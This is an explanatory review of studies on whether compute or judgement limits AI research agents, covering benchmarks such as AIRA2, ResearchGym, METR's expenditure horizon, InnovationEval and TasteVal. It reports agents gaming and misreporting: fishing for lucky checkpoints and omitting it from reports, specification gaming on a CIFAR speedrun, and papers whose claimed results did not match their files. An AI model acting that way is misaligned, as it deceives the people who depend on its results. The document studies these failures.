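Reliable scoring mattered as much as the number of GPUs. The full system scores every solution on the same hidden data. When agents instead chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, the search built on solutions that had scored well by luck. Eight GPUs with this self-reported scoring did no better at 24 hours than one GPU with hidden scoring, and they did worse at 72 hours.

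Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight workers. It predicts a score of 100g/(g + 1), where

g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1),

For a budget of C GPU-hours, the best number of workers is about √(0.54C), so when the budget doubles, it is best to use 1.4 times as many workers and run each 1.4 times as long. For 24 GPU-hours, this gives about four workers running for six hours, with a predicted score of 61. The predicted score is 57 for one worker running for 24 hours and 53 for 24 workers running for one hour.

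The formula fits these competitions closely, but it doesn't account for a minimum run length. If a single run took 19 hours on one GPU, 24 workers with an hour each would finish no runs. The researchers also say that the preference for more workers is specific to their system. The language model had a large effect too. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the 24-hour score from 71.8 to 81.5 on the same eight GPUs.

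### Parallel jobs on a single GPU

The number of jobs or agents working at once is a separate choice from the number of GPUs. In one test, *AutoScientists* gave a team of agents a single H100, so the agents could discuss ideas in parallel but had to take turns running GPU experiments.

*ResearchGym* tested whether a tool for running jobs in parallel would help an agent. The benchmark uses five papers honoured at 2025 conferences, divided into 39 subtasks. The agent gets each paper's code with the data, older methods and scoring scripts, but without the paper's new method, and has to find a method that beats the older ones. In the main tests, an agent running on GPT-5 had one A100 GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run.

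Only one of 15 runs beat the older methods. That run, on explaining predictions from time series, also beat the method that the researchers had removed, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On average, progress levelled off after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries and the results did not improve.

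The agent's average score on the main subtasks fell from 39% of the original papers' results to 13% when it had the tool for running jobs in parallel, and the share of subtasks it completed fell from 26.5% to 11.2%. On three of the five tasks, it produced no valid result for the main subtask. In one run, it launched three reinforcement-learning jobs, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. On the task about learning new classes, however, it scored 66% with the tool, compared with an average of 40% without it.

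The comparison seems to rest on one run per task with the tool, and results without it varied widely between runs. The jobs also had to share one GPU, so the tool gave the agent more to coordinate but no more computing power. The result therefore does not conflict with that of AIRA2, in which each worker had its own GPU and a separate program assigned the work.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) also found little benefit from parallel work on one GPU. Agents had 24 hours and an A100 for each of 14 MLE-bench competitions. A single agent beat 66.5% of human entries on average, and three working independently on the same machine beat 67.8%, a difference well within the noise. When the three could message each other, the average fell to 58.9%, and 33% of their runs won a medal, compared with 56% for the single agent.

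It is unclear what parallel agents should share. AIRA2's workers share scored programs, which may be more useful than messages, but AIRA2 also differs in many other ways from systems whose agents share messages. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studies how agents store and reuse experience, but only for attempts made in sequence.

Agents with several GPUs do not always use them well. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) gave agents eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours to improve published scientific models. The GPUs were often idle, and the agents often ran experiments one after another when they could have run them at the same time. But keeping the GPUs busy is not enough to get good results, as *ComputeWise* also found. OpenAI's Codex typically wrote one long script within the first hour, then waited while it ran more than a hundred experiments. Codex improved the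 models by an average of 4.4%, compared with 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which kept checking results and choosing new experiments throughout the 12 hours.

Zhong and colleagues then gave both agents instructions for managing experiments, finding ideas and reviewing their own progress every hour. The average improvement rose to 20.1% for Opus and 8.1% for Codex. The researchers added all three kinds at once, so the results do not show how much of the increase came from better use of the GPUs.

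The more recent agents in *Athanor* had less trouble keeping their GPUs supplied with work. Each ran on Claude Opus 5.5 with eight GPUs, and the surrounding system ran the jobs and reported each result as it arrived. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, but GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent to assign work for less than 1% of the GPU-hours.

### A few long attempts or many short ones

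An agent with a fixed number of hours can also choose how long each attempt lasts. One long attempt is better than two of half the length only if its chance of success is higher than the chance that at least one of the short attempts succeeds. For example, if three-hour attempts independently succeed 30% of the time, a six-hour attempt has to succeed more than 51% of the time.

Brilliantov and colleagues measured this trade-off on 29 MLE-bench competitions with two language models. In each attempt, an agent could explore the data and run small tests, but it had to finish with one full training run and one submission. The researchers varied the time limit per attempt up to 12 hours, and single attempts kept improving as the limit rose. But when they combined as many attempts as fitted into six hours and took the submission with the best validation score, the results levelled off at a limit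 of about three hours. Beyond that, the improvement in each attempt was roughly offset by having fewer attempts.

The agents used much less time than the longest limits allowed, including the 12-hour limit. The three-hour figure also depends on the size of these competitions and would be far too short for research with longer training runs.

The researchers also compared three ways of using 24 hours. Agents could make independent attempts of up to six hours, make a series of attempts that each improved on the last, or work in one continuous session with as many training runs and submissions as they liked. The table shows the average percentage of human entries beaten by the submission with the best validation score and by the one that did best on the hidden test.

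| Use of 24 hours | Chosen submission | Best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt improves on the last | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Independent attempts produced a best submission almost as good as the continuous session's, but selecting by validation score often missed it. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this is because each attempt makes its own split of the data, so the scores are not comparable. In a 12-hour test, they started all the attempts from a shared baseline with one split. The gap between the best submission and the chosen one shrank from 5.4 points to 2.0, but the best submission became worse, so the chosen one did not improve.

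In a continuous session, the agent can also reuse checkpoints, data-loading code and earlier results instead of rebuilding them. The session uses more tokens because the model rereads a growing history at every step, but the tokens cost only about $12 per session, compared with $24 to $85 for 24 hours on the GPU.

Weaker models may do better with shorter attempts. With Kimi K3, one long session beat shorter independent attempts by 4.5 percentage points on average. With the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, the long session did 4.0 points worse, although it won more medals. The smaller model can process less text at once, so it may lose important details when the software summarises a long session.

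Agents also work differently depending on how much time they expect to have. In another test, Brilliantov and colleagues gave agents almost identical instructions but different time limits, and the agents' scores after the same number of hours differed considerably. An agent told at the start that it has 24 hours can plan for all of them, but one given a 12-hour extension has already committed to a shorter plan. This may partly explain why the extra 12 hours in *ResearchGym* did not help.

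## Is experiment cost what holds automated research back?

Extra GPUs and hours have helped some research agents a great deal and others hardly at all, and researchers draw opposite conclusions. Some think compute is the limit, because agents now write code so easily that experiments have become the scarce input. Others think the limit is the agents' judgement, because they choose poor experiments, misread the results and would waste a larger budget too.

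### The argument for compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presents an early version of the argument. It reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, but its compute would grow only at the usual rate.

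The five researchers, who came from the interviewers' own networks, guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. Some expected only small gains from better planning, while others thought that avoiding misguided experiments and stopping runs early could get much more from the same hardware. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative.

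*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the same question, uses an economic formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of progress, L is research labour and C is compute, all as multiples of today's level. The more negative ρ is, the less easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is −0.2 and labour is unlimited, the labour term vanishes and Y is 2^5 = 32, close to the essay's figure of about 30. With 900 times the labour, the formula gives a pace about ten times today's, which is within the range that the five researchers guessed. But if ρ were −1, even unlimited labour would only double the pace, and the essay quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of ρ.

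In September 2026, OpenAI called compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Its researchers were using coding agents more, but its compute had also grown significantly, so either could explain the record.

A more informative episode began on 7 August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other reinforcement-learning work onto the freed GPUs, which offset about 85% of the drop. If they had lacked experiments to run, more of those GPUs would probably have stayed idle. The episode does not show how useful the replacement experiments were.

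Both accounts involve people with good judgement, or AI systems assumed to have it. Forethought's imaginary copies are as skilled as the employees they replace. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The two accounts are good evidence that compute limits skilled teams, which already use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. They provide much less evidence about agents that choose their own experiments.

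### The argument for judgement

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that choose their own experiments and concluded that "compute is not the bottleneck". Their system, ResearchArena, gives an agent a computer science topic and short guidelines, then leaves it to find an idea, run the experiments and write a paper. Three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 topics. AI reviewers read each paper along with its code and logs, and two of the researchers then checked each paper by hand.

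None of the papers was good enough for a leading conference. The most common serious fault was an experiment too small to support its conclusion, such as one that used a single small dataset or a single seed. This fault appeared in 26% of Claude Code's papers, 41% of Codex's and 82% of Kimi Code's. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on its projects, about four hours on average compared with 13 for Claude Code. In 77% of Kimi Code's papers, the reported results or methods did not match the files.

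To test whether limited compute was holding back the results, Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight topics that needed a GPU, using Codex on H100s instead of a slower workstation GPU. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

With only 24 papers from the faster hardware, the fall in scores could easily be due to chance. If the scores vary about as much as another AI reviewer's scores for Codex's papers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25. The result would still rule out a gain of much more than 0.2 points. The reviewers' instructions set the standard for acceptance at 8, so faster GPUs alone would not have made these papers acceptable.

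However, Codex was probably the agent least likely to benefit from extra compute. It planned the fewest experiments, an average of 5.7 per project, and its experiments were too small about as often on topics that needed a GPU (42%) as on those that didn't (40%). For Claude Code, the figures were 33% and 13%, which suggests that the compute and time GPU work requires affected what it attempted. Under the guidelines, agents also had to cut seeds, models and datasets if a plan exceeded the time budget, so a tight budget could lead directly to an experiment that was too small. The paper lists the new hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so it is unclear how much extra compute Codex had.

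A cleaner test is a task where each attempt takes very little time and compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents trying to speed up the training of a small image classifier. The best existing program trained in 1.98 seconds on one GPU, so up to 1,800 runs fit in an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five tries with up to 100 million tokens, and neither beat it. Claude Fable 5 set a new best result, but it also exploited loopholes in the task.

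More compute has clearly helped elsewhere. In AIRA2, going from one GPU to four added 14 points at 24 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain from compute came from reasoning and how much from the language model recalling material about the public competitions used as tests. Their system also scored every candidate on the same hidden data, so the agents did not have to judge their own results.

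### Agents and people with the same money

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a way to compare agents and people at equal spending. It is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the human for larger ones. The measure assumes that agents start quickly but run out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

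METR applied it to the nanoGPT speedrun. Prime Intellect's agents competed to use the fewest training steps, but in METR's version the aim is to reach the same loss in the least time on eight H100s. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours of work and added up to a 9.8% improvement. It combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind the other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. If an agent has achieved an improvement of a(x) per cent after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the point where

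a(x) = x/2,500.

METR then ran agents based on six models for five days, spending up to $10,000 on each, including tokens and GPU time. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds and had constant access to 32 H100s. METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times to remove the effect of luck.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting one and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster, while METR's estimate implies that a person would gain 4% for $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their scores seemed to rise during the search, but the gains disappeared when METR retested the programs, so the two models had only been selecting lucky runs.

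Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes this to its own software, which gave the agents so many GPUs that they ran experiments inefficiently. It doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the result much, and the arithmetic supports this. If Opus had reached its final 1.5% almost at once, its horizon would have been 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750, only slightly longer than $3,300, so it needed better ideas to reach a much longer horizon.

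The human contributors used far less compute. One spent about $3,000 on GPUs for 18 records, or less than $170 each, and ran experiments mostly one after another on a single GPU. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, the average 24 hours of work per record would cost $3,600. One interviewee said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". GPT-5.5, by contrast, tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas.

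The dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's estimate also leaves out the contributors' GPU costs and much of their background reading and thinking. The finding that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress does not depend on these dollar figures.

### Rediscovering a published method

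Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave agents much more compute and a harder problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

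Fable's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to.

Both agents also used part of their budget to repeat almost identical training runs. Such repeats are useful for measuring noise, but the agents used the random variation to make their methods look better. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report did not mention its repeats.

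Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It apparently drew the wrong conclusion from them, since an agent that knows a method works should suspect its own code or settings when a test fails. Fable 5 also fell short, even with the text of the paper, so finding the idea was not the only difficulty.

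The evaluation covers only one human discovery, SDPO, which sets a high bar because it is a published success, while failed human projects mostly stay unpublished. An agent that falls short of it may still match a typical researcher. Owen and Bye's account also omits how much compute SDPO's inventors used, so the test can't establish whether 3,000 GPU-hours would have been enough for them. The repeated runs show that the agents wasted some of their budget, but a larger budget might still have helped.

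### Forty GPU-hours for agents and experts

*TasteVal* measures judgement more directly by giving agents and human experts the same compute. Each has 40 hours on one H100, within 120 hours of wall-clock time, to get the best score on a machine learning task. The person or model under test only designs experiments and interprets results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so coding skill has little effect on the comparison. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each of eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

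The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the number of GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score divided by the number the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 GPU-hours to do what took the best expert 40. Opus 4.8, the model with the longest horizon in METR's study, had a multiplier of 0.84, slightly worse than the experts but well within the margin of error.

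The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Newer models have therefore improved faster at reaching a good result with little compute than at surpassing it.

Even the strong models were worse than the experts at judging noise. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also combined several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through. These habits may have done little harm because the tasks were designed to have fast, precise scoring.

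Real research often lacks such a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this could be chance. Human experts might also have done worse on the harder version, since none tried it. Still, the drop suggests that agents' judgement depends partly on getting reliable feedback after every run.

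*TasteVal* shows that good judgement can replace compute on small tasks, and that the best model now has better judgement than the experts in the test. It does not test the choice of research problem, and the experts could not use AI to help design or interpret their experiments. The comparison also excludes the cost of the people and models. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the study's GPU price, 40 GPU-hours cost $100, so compute was about 1% of the cost of an expert's attempt and about a third of the cost of the model's.

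### From small tests to large training runs

Attempts in most of these tests take little compute. A run in the nanoGPT speedrun takes less than a fifth of a GPU-hour, and the whole *TasteVal* budget would cover about an eighth of one run at Hugging Face. An agent therefore has enough compute to correct many of its other mistakes, so its remaining failures are likely to come from judgement. The tests can show that judgement is a problem, but not that compute would be plentiful in research with larger models.

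Small tests may also favour the wrong skills. METR pointed out in an earlier note, from April 2026, that the speedrun model has only 124 million parameters, and that tricks which help at this size may not help at 100 billion. Some do carry over, such as the Muon optimizer, which came from the speedrun and was later used to train large commercial models. The four speedrun records credited to AI agents at that time were fairly shallow, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones. But one of those agents found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

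Some ideas can't be judged on small models. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Even a researcher with excellent judgement would need a large run to discover that it works. The interviewees also said that coding time tends to limit small experiments, whereas compute limits large ones. If so, coding agents will speed up small experiments most, and compute will still limit large ones.

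Tests with more realistic costs are only starting to appear. OpenRSI, an open research community, has published previews of benchmark tasks that would use between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, or about $14,500 to $52,000 at *TasteVal*'s GPU price. An agent with enough GPUs could waste thousands of dollars in an afternoon by rerunning these tasks' experiments in the hope of a lucky result.

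### How wasted runs create a shortage of compute

The two answers fit together if poor judgement uses up a budget that would otherwise be enough. Suppose an agent has a compute budget B, each run costs c, and a share w of its runs teaches it nothing. It then gets B(1 − w)/c useful runs. If each useful run has a chance p of success, the agent's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^(B(1 − w)/c).

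The table uses invented numbers, with 300 GPU-hours per run and a 20% chance that a useful run succeeds. Useful runs are rounded down.

| Budget (GPU-hours) | Runs | Chance of success with no waste | Chance with 60% of runs wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | 49% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 7,500 | 25 | 99.6% | 89% |

With 3,000 GPU-hours, the wasteful agent fails 41% of the time. Eliminating the waste would raise its chance of success to 89% with no extra compute. Its owner could reasonably conclude that it needs more compute instead, but reaching the same success rate that way would take 7,500 GPU-hours. With 900 GPU-hours, even an agent that wastes nothing fails about half the time, so compute is a real limit, although waste still makes the outcome much worse.

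Some agents waste runs by repeating known failures or finishing runs whose results no longer matter, and others by trying tiny variations. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied agents that build models for tabular data. The agents repeatedly fixed the same bugs, and often failed to tune their models' settings even with much of the budget left. They also analysed the data but did not use the analysis in later decisions.

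These faults have fairly simple remedies. Au and colleagues added a shared debugging adviser, which told every branch of the search what the others had learned about errors and limits. Together with better instructions and a search method that explored more widely, this recovered some of the wasted compute. More thinking between experiments may also help. In *TasteVal*, requiring Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments appeared to make it 1.38 times as compute-efficient, and raised the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement is uncertain. But when a run costs hundreds of dollars, even a small improvement could save enough money to cover a lot of extra thinking.

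Besides preventing waste, better judgement can raise p by helping the agent choose better ideas, and can make it more likely to notice when a result is wrong. Extra compute cannot make up for missed errors. If the agent selects lucky runs, extra compute makes the problem worse, because more runs give it more chances of a misleadingly good result.

If agents' judgement keeps improving as quickly as the *TasteVal* trend suggests, they will waste less, and compute will become the tighter limit in more projects, as OpenAI expects. Agents that still give up on good ideas after several failed tests, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO, would benefit more from better judgement than from more compute at almost any budget.

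A direct test would vary both factors, for example by giving the same agent half or all of a compute budget, with or without an expert to choose its experiments. Three repeats of each combination would take 12 runs. At *TasteVal*'s scale, these runs would use 360 GPU-hours, or about $900 of compute, but the results would apply only to cheap experiments. On the largest OpenRSI task, they would use about 188,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $470,000.
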